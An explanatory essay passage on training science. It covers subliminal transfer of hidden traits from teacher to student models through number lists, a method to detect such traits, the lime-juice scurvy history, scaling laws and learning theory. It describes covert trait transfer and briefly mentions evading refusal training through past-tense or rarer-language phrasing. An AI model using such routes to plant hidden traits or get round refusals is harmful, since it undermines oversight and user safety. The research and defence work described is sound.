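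The work on capabilities shows that one vector probably doesn't explain everything, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that it does. Besides letter counting, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to imitate a small network with 420 random weights, which turns four numbers into four others. This function could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and ordinary answers, with all digits removed, explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. The student needed the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. When it trained only on the words the teacher had written, it learned to answer with four numbers, but not which numbers to give.

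The researchers then fitted a steering vector directly to each task, using correct answers the students never saw, and compared it with the best student.

| Test | Steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, whole-number inputs as in the teacher's training | 39% of variation | 38% of variation |
| Random network, inputs halfway between whole numbers | 11% of variation | 29% of variation |
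| Letter counts from 0 to 10 | 48.8% correct | 59.8% correct |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15, absent from the teacher's training | 0.0% correct | 11.1% correct |

The vector did about as well as the student on familiar inputs to the random network, but much worse on new ones. So the student had learned something more general than a single vector at one layer could provide. A single vector explains a preference, such as a love of owls, better than it explains a skill. Vectors at several layers might match the student more closely.

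### The output layer

Madl found a way for a trait to pass between models that doesn't require them to start from the same weights. A language model's output layer has a row of numbers for each token and scores the token by comparing this row with the model's last internal state. Tokens with similar rows, such as "seven" and "eight", therefore tend to become more or less likely together.

Madl trained the small model Pythia-410M to favour "seven". Madl then trained a student model to match this teacher's probabilities for every token except "seven", which was left out of the loss. The student's probability of saying "seven" still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. When Madl edited the student's row for "seven" so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours, the probability fell below 0.001. A random edit of the same size had no effect.

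The trait also passed as strongly to RedPajama-INCITE-3B, a model that other developers had trained separately, as to a copy of the teacher's original model. Models that learn from similar text develop similar neighbours for "seven", so the signal means much the same in both.

This result is less mysterious than the owl experiment because the neighbours of "owl" include "eagle", so the training signal isn't really unrelated to the trait. Madl also tried lists of numbers from a teacher with a favourite digit. Editing the output row still stopped the transfer, but the transfer was small even before the edit (a probability of 0.017). Madl doesn't claim that the output row is the main carrier of preferences.

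It also does not carry every trait. Madl trained another teacher to agree with whatever a user claimed, true or false, and left words of agreement and correction out of the student's loss. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's habit, and 59% when Madl also left out the neighbours of those words. By contrast, leaving out the neighbours of "seven" had cut its probability from 0.49 to 0.03. The habit of agreeing seems to depend on the layers before the output.

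Several of these accounts are compatible because they describe different stages. The signal appears in the data at divergence tokens, the student learns a steering vector from them, and the output layer turns the change into words. In the "seven" experiment, one direction in the model's internal state explained 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's score changed, and the tokens it raised were largely the neighbours of "seven". Madl therefore treats steering and entanglement as two descriptions of one mechanism in that experiment. The accounts conflict only when someone claims that one carrier explains every case, as in the strong version of the entangled-token account for numbers.

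### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to fine-tune the student. LoRA trains two thin tables and adds their product to a table of weights, rather than training the whole table. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, the thinnest version (rank 1) trains 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

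In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. Students of a wolf-loving teacher, trained with Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in at most 13.1% when tested with no system prompt. Blank and colleagues had also seen no transfer when they trained all the weights, and thought transfer required an adaptive optimiser, an update rule that adjusts the step size for each weight.

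In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues traced the pattern across ranks to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, and it was far too low for the lowest ones. With a suitable rate for each, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on about 26,000 lists, the rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

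However, the second kind of student also acquired the preference strongly when trained on 500,000 lists. The preference also transferred with a plain optimiser when the student trained on 100,000 different lists, but not when it repeated 10,000 lists for the same number of steps. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) likewise found in *Subliminal Steering* that transfer needs neither low rank nor an adaptive optimiser when the teacher has a steering vector instead of an instruction.

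So the effect isn't an artefact of LoRA, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce. Feng and colleagues suspect that a hidden preference is a simple change to the model, and that anything that favours simple changes, including low rank and more varied data, also favours the preference. They chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so their figures show how much transfer can occur, not how much an engineer should expect. They also used the same system prompt in training and testing, so their results don't contradict what Nief and colleagues found about prompts.

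### Green from emerald, and cats in pictures

A student may acquire something other than its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong found that training on numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of them a closely related answer did. Testing only for the teacher's favourite would have missed much of the effect.

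Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, included teachers that hated their animal. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. For cats, training on the numbers passed on the topic but not the feeling. The result was different for crimson, which was the favourite colour in 65% of answers from students whose teacher loved it but only 3% from students whose teacher hated it.

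The same study tested whether the effect crosses from text to images. The students were versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both, and were trained only on numbers. After training, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like their teacher's topic. The study also used students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. Colours changed by only 0.6 points on average. The generator seems to take a colour from one key word, such as "dress", but an animal from the whole prompt, so a small shift across every word changes the animal but hardly affects the colour.

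### What the search for a carrier corrected

Researchers established that traits pass between models, and that the teacher's trait is responsible, before anyone had identified a carrier. No later account of the carrier has overturned this. Some corrections came from better comparisons rather than the search for a carrier. Training with more data and other learning rates showed that low rank isn't necessary, and experiments with teachers that hated cats showed that a student's "preference" may be little more than a topic.

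The search for what carries the trait changed the rule that teacher and student must share a starting model. The rule holds for letter counting and mostly holds for preferences that pass through numbers. It does not hold for traits that pass through the output layer, so developers can't rely on a different starting model to block those. Andrew Draganov and colleagues found another exception, which they call phantom transfer, when their teachers answered ordinary requests instead of listing numbers. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators attributed this transfer to subtle hints that the filters had missed. If so, the trait passed through the meaning of the text, and the data was not unrelated.

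Knowing more about the carrier may also help researchers find a trait that nobody suspected. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, had one teacher write data for seven different tasks and trained a separate student on each. They reasoned that the trait should change every student's weights similarly, while the skills for each task should vary. Suppose that three students' weights move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 8 and 5 in the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1, but dividing each average by its variance ranks the trait higher, at about 150 against 0.8.

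Egan and colleagues used a version of this calculation for many directions at once. They recovered the teachers' favourite animals without knowing them in advance, and removed the preferences with almost no loss of skill. The calculation returns a direction even if the teacher had no hidden trait. To find out what the direction does, a researcher has to exaggerate it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

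## Does a training explanation hold for new models and conditions?

The British navy learned to prevent scurvy with lemon juice, then switched to lime juice and lost much of the protection without noticing. In 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS Salisbury, divided 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs and, as *Scurvy* recounts, gave each pair a different remedy. The remedies included vinegar, dilute sulphuric acid, cider and sea water. The two men who got oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one was fit for duty in six days. The James Lind Library calls this "controlled empiricism", because Lind gave no reason for his choice of remedies.

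Lloyd (1963) explains in *The Conquest of Scurvy* that doctors knew little about the cause of scurvy beyond its link with salted food, and that the leading theories attributed it to the climate or the air. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, sailors and naval surgeons trusted what they had seen, while many physicians on shore dismissed it because it fitted no known theory of disease. The Admiralty first ordered lemon juice for its sailors in 1795. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780, but only two between 1806 and 1810.

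### From lemons to limes

In 1860 the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Idle Words (2010) gives the main reason as a preference for buying from British plantations. Many people thought that acid was what prevented scurvy, so the change also seemed medically sound. Their reasoning went like this:

1. Lemon juice prevents scurvy.
2. It does so because it is acidic.
3. Lime juice is at least as acidic.
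4. So lime juice prevents scurvy at least as well.

The mistake is in step 2. Lemon juice works because it contains vitamin C, which the body needs to replace collagen, a protein in skin and other tissue. Fresh lime juice gives about a quarter as much protection, and the navy's juice had often lost even that after standing in the open air and passing through copper pipes. Anyone who knew about vitamin C would have asked how much of it limes contain and how much survives storage, but people who thought the acid made the juice work had no reason to ask, because the juice stays sour after the vitamin has gone.

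Ships had also become faster, so most crews reached port and fresh food before they could fall ill. The failure became obvious only on long polar journeys. In 1875 a British expedition set out for the North Pole with plenty of lime juice, and many of its men got scurvy. Some doctors then began to doubt the whole dietary explanation and blamed bacterial poisons in preserved meat. The medical editorial *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) described the accepted view of scurvy as "an article of medical faith". In 1911 a doctor on Robert Scott's last Antarctic expedition told his companions that bacteria caused scurvy by making the blood acidic. The expedition had brought a sodium salt to counteract the acid.

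Researchers rediscovered the truth using guinea pigs, which, like humans, cannot make their own vitamin C. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs fed on grain developed a disease much like scurvy. Others could then use the animals to compare foods, and in 1918 these tests showed that lime juice was only weakly effective against scurvy. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated vitamin C in 1928, and *Vitamin C fortification* describes how King and Waugh then extracted it from lemon juice.

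The animal tests exposed the error before anyone had identified the vitamin. Knowing the mechanism would have prevented the mistake, but so would testing lime juice on people or animals short of vitamin C. The navy also had evidence against step 2 from the start. BlueSci's *forgotten knowledge* points out that Lind had shown that sulphuric acid and vinegar did not cure scurvy.

### Williamson on extrapolation

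An engineer takes a similar risk when using a result from one model to guide the training of another. For example, training with random rewards greatly improved Qwen's performance in mathematics but did little for most of the other models researchers tried.

Williamson argues that researchers need evidence of similar mechanisms before they can extend a causal claim from one population to another. The populations always differ in some way, but only some differences matter. If researchers had to establish the claim in the new population to learn which ones matter, they would no longer need to extrapolate. His main examples come from the cancer agency IARC.

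| Substance | Evidence from animals | Evidence about mechanisms | IARC's view of the risk to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzo[a]pyrene, found in smoke | Causes cancer | Works in much the same way in humans | Established, although no study had measured people's exposure and their cancers |
| d-Limonene, found in citrus peel | Causes cancer in male rats | Depends on a protein that only male rats have | Not established |
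| DEHP, used to soften plastics | Causes liver tumours in rats and mice | In 2000, seemed not to apply to humans; by 2011, researchers had found other routes that did | Lowered in 2000, raised again in 2011 |

DEHP shows the weakness of this kind of evidence. In 2000 IARC knew of one real mechanism and had good reason to think it irrelevant to people, but it did not yet know about the others. Knowing one mechanism can also lead people to expect an effect that does not occur. Nikolai Anitschkow showed that cholesterol in food damages the arteries of rabbits, and humans have the same mechanism. But rats fed cholesterol did not develop the damage, probably because something else in their bodies counteracted it, and Anitschkow could not rule out that humans were like rats.

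Howick and others distrust extrapolation from mechanisms because researchers usually understand mechanisms incompletely, and because a drug can have opposite effects in different circumstances. One alternative is to repeat the test under many conditions. If a chemical causes cancer in mice, dogs and monkeys, it probably does so in humans, whatever the mechanism. In Francesco Guala's example from economics, researchers could apply laboratory findings about bidding to auctions for oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico without knowing in detail how bidders decide.

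Williamson accepts such methods, but sees them as ways to show that two mechanisms are similar without describing either. This removes much of the disagreement, because both sides can approve of the same experiments. They still differ over whether the experiments support a conclusion about mechanisms or only about effects.

But repeated tests help only if they include the condition that matters. The navy had years of apparent success with lime juice, and a thousand more short voyages would have added no evidence that it worked, because the crews would have stayed healthy without it. If the navy had known about vitamin C, it would have known to test the juice on people who had gone months without fresh food. Researchers can vary the seed, data and architecture of small neural networks with fairly little compute. Testing sizes up to that of the largest models takes much more, and the largest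 models are often where they want to apply the result.

### Predicting loss without a mechanism

Scaling laws are the best example of successful extrapolation in AI without a known mechanism. They predict a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The usual formula is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little text. Researchers train many small models, choose the values of E, A, B, a and b that fit the results best, and use them to predict the loss of a larger model.

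In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These values give the following predictions for two DeepMind models that took roughly the same amount of computation to train.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
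| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

DeepMind reasoned that its Gopher model had been trained on too little text for its size. To test this, it trained Chinchilla, a model one quarter the size of Gopher, on more text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most benchmarks.

Earlier extrapolations had gone wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making both about 3.2 times as large. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, report that early language models were trained on too little text because of Kaplan's advice. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count the weights and how carefully to tune small models. Hoffmann's values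 are also doubtful, since Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that they fit the original data poorly.

Lourie and colleagues found that poor tuning was the main reason scaling laws had seemed unreliable to many researchers for models with fewer than about 100 million weights. They fitted a law to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings (such as the learning rate) at each size, they could see no law. It became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

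They still advise caution about long extrapolations, because small errors grow. If the true value of b is 0.30 and a researcher estimates 0.28, the predicted data term will be about 5% too large after a tenfold increase in text and about 15% too large after a thousandfold increase.

### From loss to capabilities

Developers care more about what a model can do than about its average loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, went up and down, showed no clear trend, or stayed near chance and then jumped.

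The trends also depended on seemingly minor choices, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than models trained on C4 when the researchers compared models with the same loss on C4 text. The order reversed when they compared models with the same loss on computer code. But some of the irregularity came from limited experiments. One task showed no trend across models with similar losses, but a trend appeared in a study with a wider range of losses.

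Other research is more encouraging. In 2025 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, settings or architecture. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows that the data matters, since models trained on different data with equal amounts of computation scored differently on the same tests.

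These findings are compatible. Suppose every model with a loss of 2.4 or 2.3 scores 0% on addition, and every model with a loss of 2.2 scores 60%. The loss then determines the score exactly, but a developer who had only trained models down to a loss of 2.3 could not have predicted the 60%. Models with similar average scores can also have different abilities, at least after fine-tuning, as McCoy and colleagues' 100 versions of BERT did.

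Forecasting is difficult partly because average loss leaves out most of the detail. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1, it has probably learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.003. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were on average 44% better than those of a standard curve based on average loss. But the forecasting network is no easier to understand than the model whose scores it predicts.

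### Predicting what a model will memorise

Nobody can yet reliably predict which texts a large model will memorise. A developer might want to know this before training, for instance because the data contain people's addresses. In 2023 Stella Biderman and others tried to predict memorisation from what smaller models trained on the same data in the same order had memorised, and from what the large model had memorised partway through training. The partly trained model was the better guide, but neither method was reliable enough. Biderman and colleagues still listed the problem as unsolved in 2026.

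A model usually memorises a text word for word only if the text appears repeatedly in its training data. It learns new text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, but tends to forget early text that doesn't come up again, so text from late in training is more likely to remain. Researchers can use these patterns to estimate roughly how much text a model will memorise, but not which text, so the patterns aren't enough for a developer who has to decide whether to remove a particular document.

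### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities as signs of progress towards a science of training:

- **Predict:** forecast a property of a model before training finishes, and ideally before it begins.
- **Intervene:** notice during training that the model is developing an unwanted property, and change course.
- **Design:** choose the properties in advance and construct a training process that reliably produces them.

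Researchers can already predict and control some results of training. Scaling laws predict a model's loss. Lee and colleagues changed when induction heads formed in a small model, and O'Brien and colleagues came close to designing what a model can do when they filtered certain biology content out of its training data.

Developers still cannot achieve some other goals that sound simple. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in 30% of its pictures of a certain profession, to match employment statistics. Training it on pictures in which 30% of the people are women is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues say that no existing training method produces the desired rate.

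They do not consider the three abilities understanding by themselves. A researcher can predict a result by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a successful recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why either works. The navy of 1806 could predict that lemon juice would keep a crew healthy, treat sailors who fell ill, and plan its rations accordingly, but it could not correctly explain why the juice worked.

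Biderman and colleagues consider all three abilities necessary for understanding. This is reasonable for prediction but less obvious for the other two. Astronomers understood eclipses long before they could move anything in space. Engineers choose the data and the update rule, so a theory of training should give them more control than astronomy gives astronomers, but it might explain an outcome well without showing how to get a different one.

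Some engineers think AI doesn't need such a theory, because developers have made enormous progress through large experiments, benchmarks and repairs to finished models. Biderman and colleagues agree that this approach works, but argue that it leaves developers unable to anticipate failures and that repairs often don't carry over to new conditions. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have got around this training by putting the request in the past tense or in a less widely used language. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model's tendency to draw white men.

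The history of scaling laws supports the engineers more than this answer suggests. DeepMind corrected Kaplan's advice with more experiments, and Lourie and colleagues made small models predictable by tuning them better. Neither group needed to know why loss follows the formula. The case for theory is stronger where ordinary tests can't reveal the failure, as on the navy's short voyages. For example, a developer who had never thought of the past tense would have no reason to test it.

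### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a mathematical theory, which they call "learning mechanics", that uses the data, architecture, objective and update rule to derive how training proceeds, what the network represents internally and how well it performs. Like Biderman and colleagues, they accept approximations, and they mostly hope to describe a network's overall features rather than every weight. But they insist on numerical predictions that experiments could prove wrong. If the programme succeeded, researchers could calculate at least the main features of the storage mechanism from the training process, so a training explanation would no longer have to leave the mechanism out.

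So far they can do this only for simple networks. Take one that multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another, so that its output is w₂w₁x, and train it to produce sx, where s is a fixed number. Let u stand for w₁w₂. If the weights start out small and equal, and the steps are tiny, the update rule makes u grow at a rate proportional to

2u(s − u)

u grows slowly while it is small, speeds up, and stops when it reaches s. If u starts at 0.001, it takes about 1.0 units of time to get halfway to s when s is 4, and about 3.5 units when s is 1. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that larger networks of this kind learn many such patterns, strongest first. The difference between animals and plants affects more of the data than the difference between dogs and cats, so the network learns it earlier. Lee and colleagues saw this order in their small network, and here it follows from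 the data and the update rule.

Researchers can also explain part of what happens when the learning rate is too high. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, each update multiplies the distance from the bottom by

1 − learning rate × curvature

where the curvature measures how sharply the bowl bends. At a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature of 150 gives −0.5, so the weights overshoot but end up half as far away. A curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so they get further away with every step. The boundary is at 200, or 2 divided by the learning rate. In many real networks trained on all their data at once, the greatest curvature rises to about this value and stays there. Theory now explains fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises in the first place.

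In ordinary networks, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so a value tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues calculated how the starting weights and the size of the updates should change with width so that the network's internal features keep developing. With these rules, the best learning rate stays almost constant, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The theory strictly applies to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues admit that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. Lourie and colleagues suggest that many methods work because large models are less sensitive to their settings.

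The closest anyone has come to deriving a storage mechanism is for modular addition. In 2023, Depen Morwani and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer, starting from only its task, architecture and objective. They proved that the solution that separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin must use sines and cosines, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms do. But the proof does not guarantee that every training run will reach that solution.

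Nothing comparable exists for large language models, and Simon and colleagues expect it to be a long time before anything does. They think their theory will be too low-level to explain by itself what a model's internal features mean, so they hope to work with interpretability researchers. They also list ten open problems that they expect researchers to solve within about a decade. One is to predict the exponents a and b in scaling laws before training any models. Researchers have proposed many explanations for these laws, but none can yet predict the exponents reliably in realistic cases.

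Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, suspects that scaling laws reflect gradual changes in a network's internal structure. The study trained small transformers to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best predictions require tracking the probability of each state, and researchers can read the model's estimates of these probabilities from its internal activity. In 16 runs of 10 million training steps, the predictions and the estimates both improved smoothly, roughly as a power law. This is a correlation, so the better estimates may not have caused the better predictions.

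One run continued to 100 million steps. The estimates got closer to the ideal probabilities for about the first 30 million steps, but later began to move away. Extrapolating from the early trend would have missed this reversal. Farrugia-Roberts then proposed that a network of limited size can't represent the ideal values exactly, and that the model had passed close to them while settling on slightly different ones. This explanation implied that the error would level off. It began to do so, although the explanation didn't match the exact numbers.
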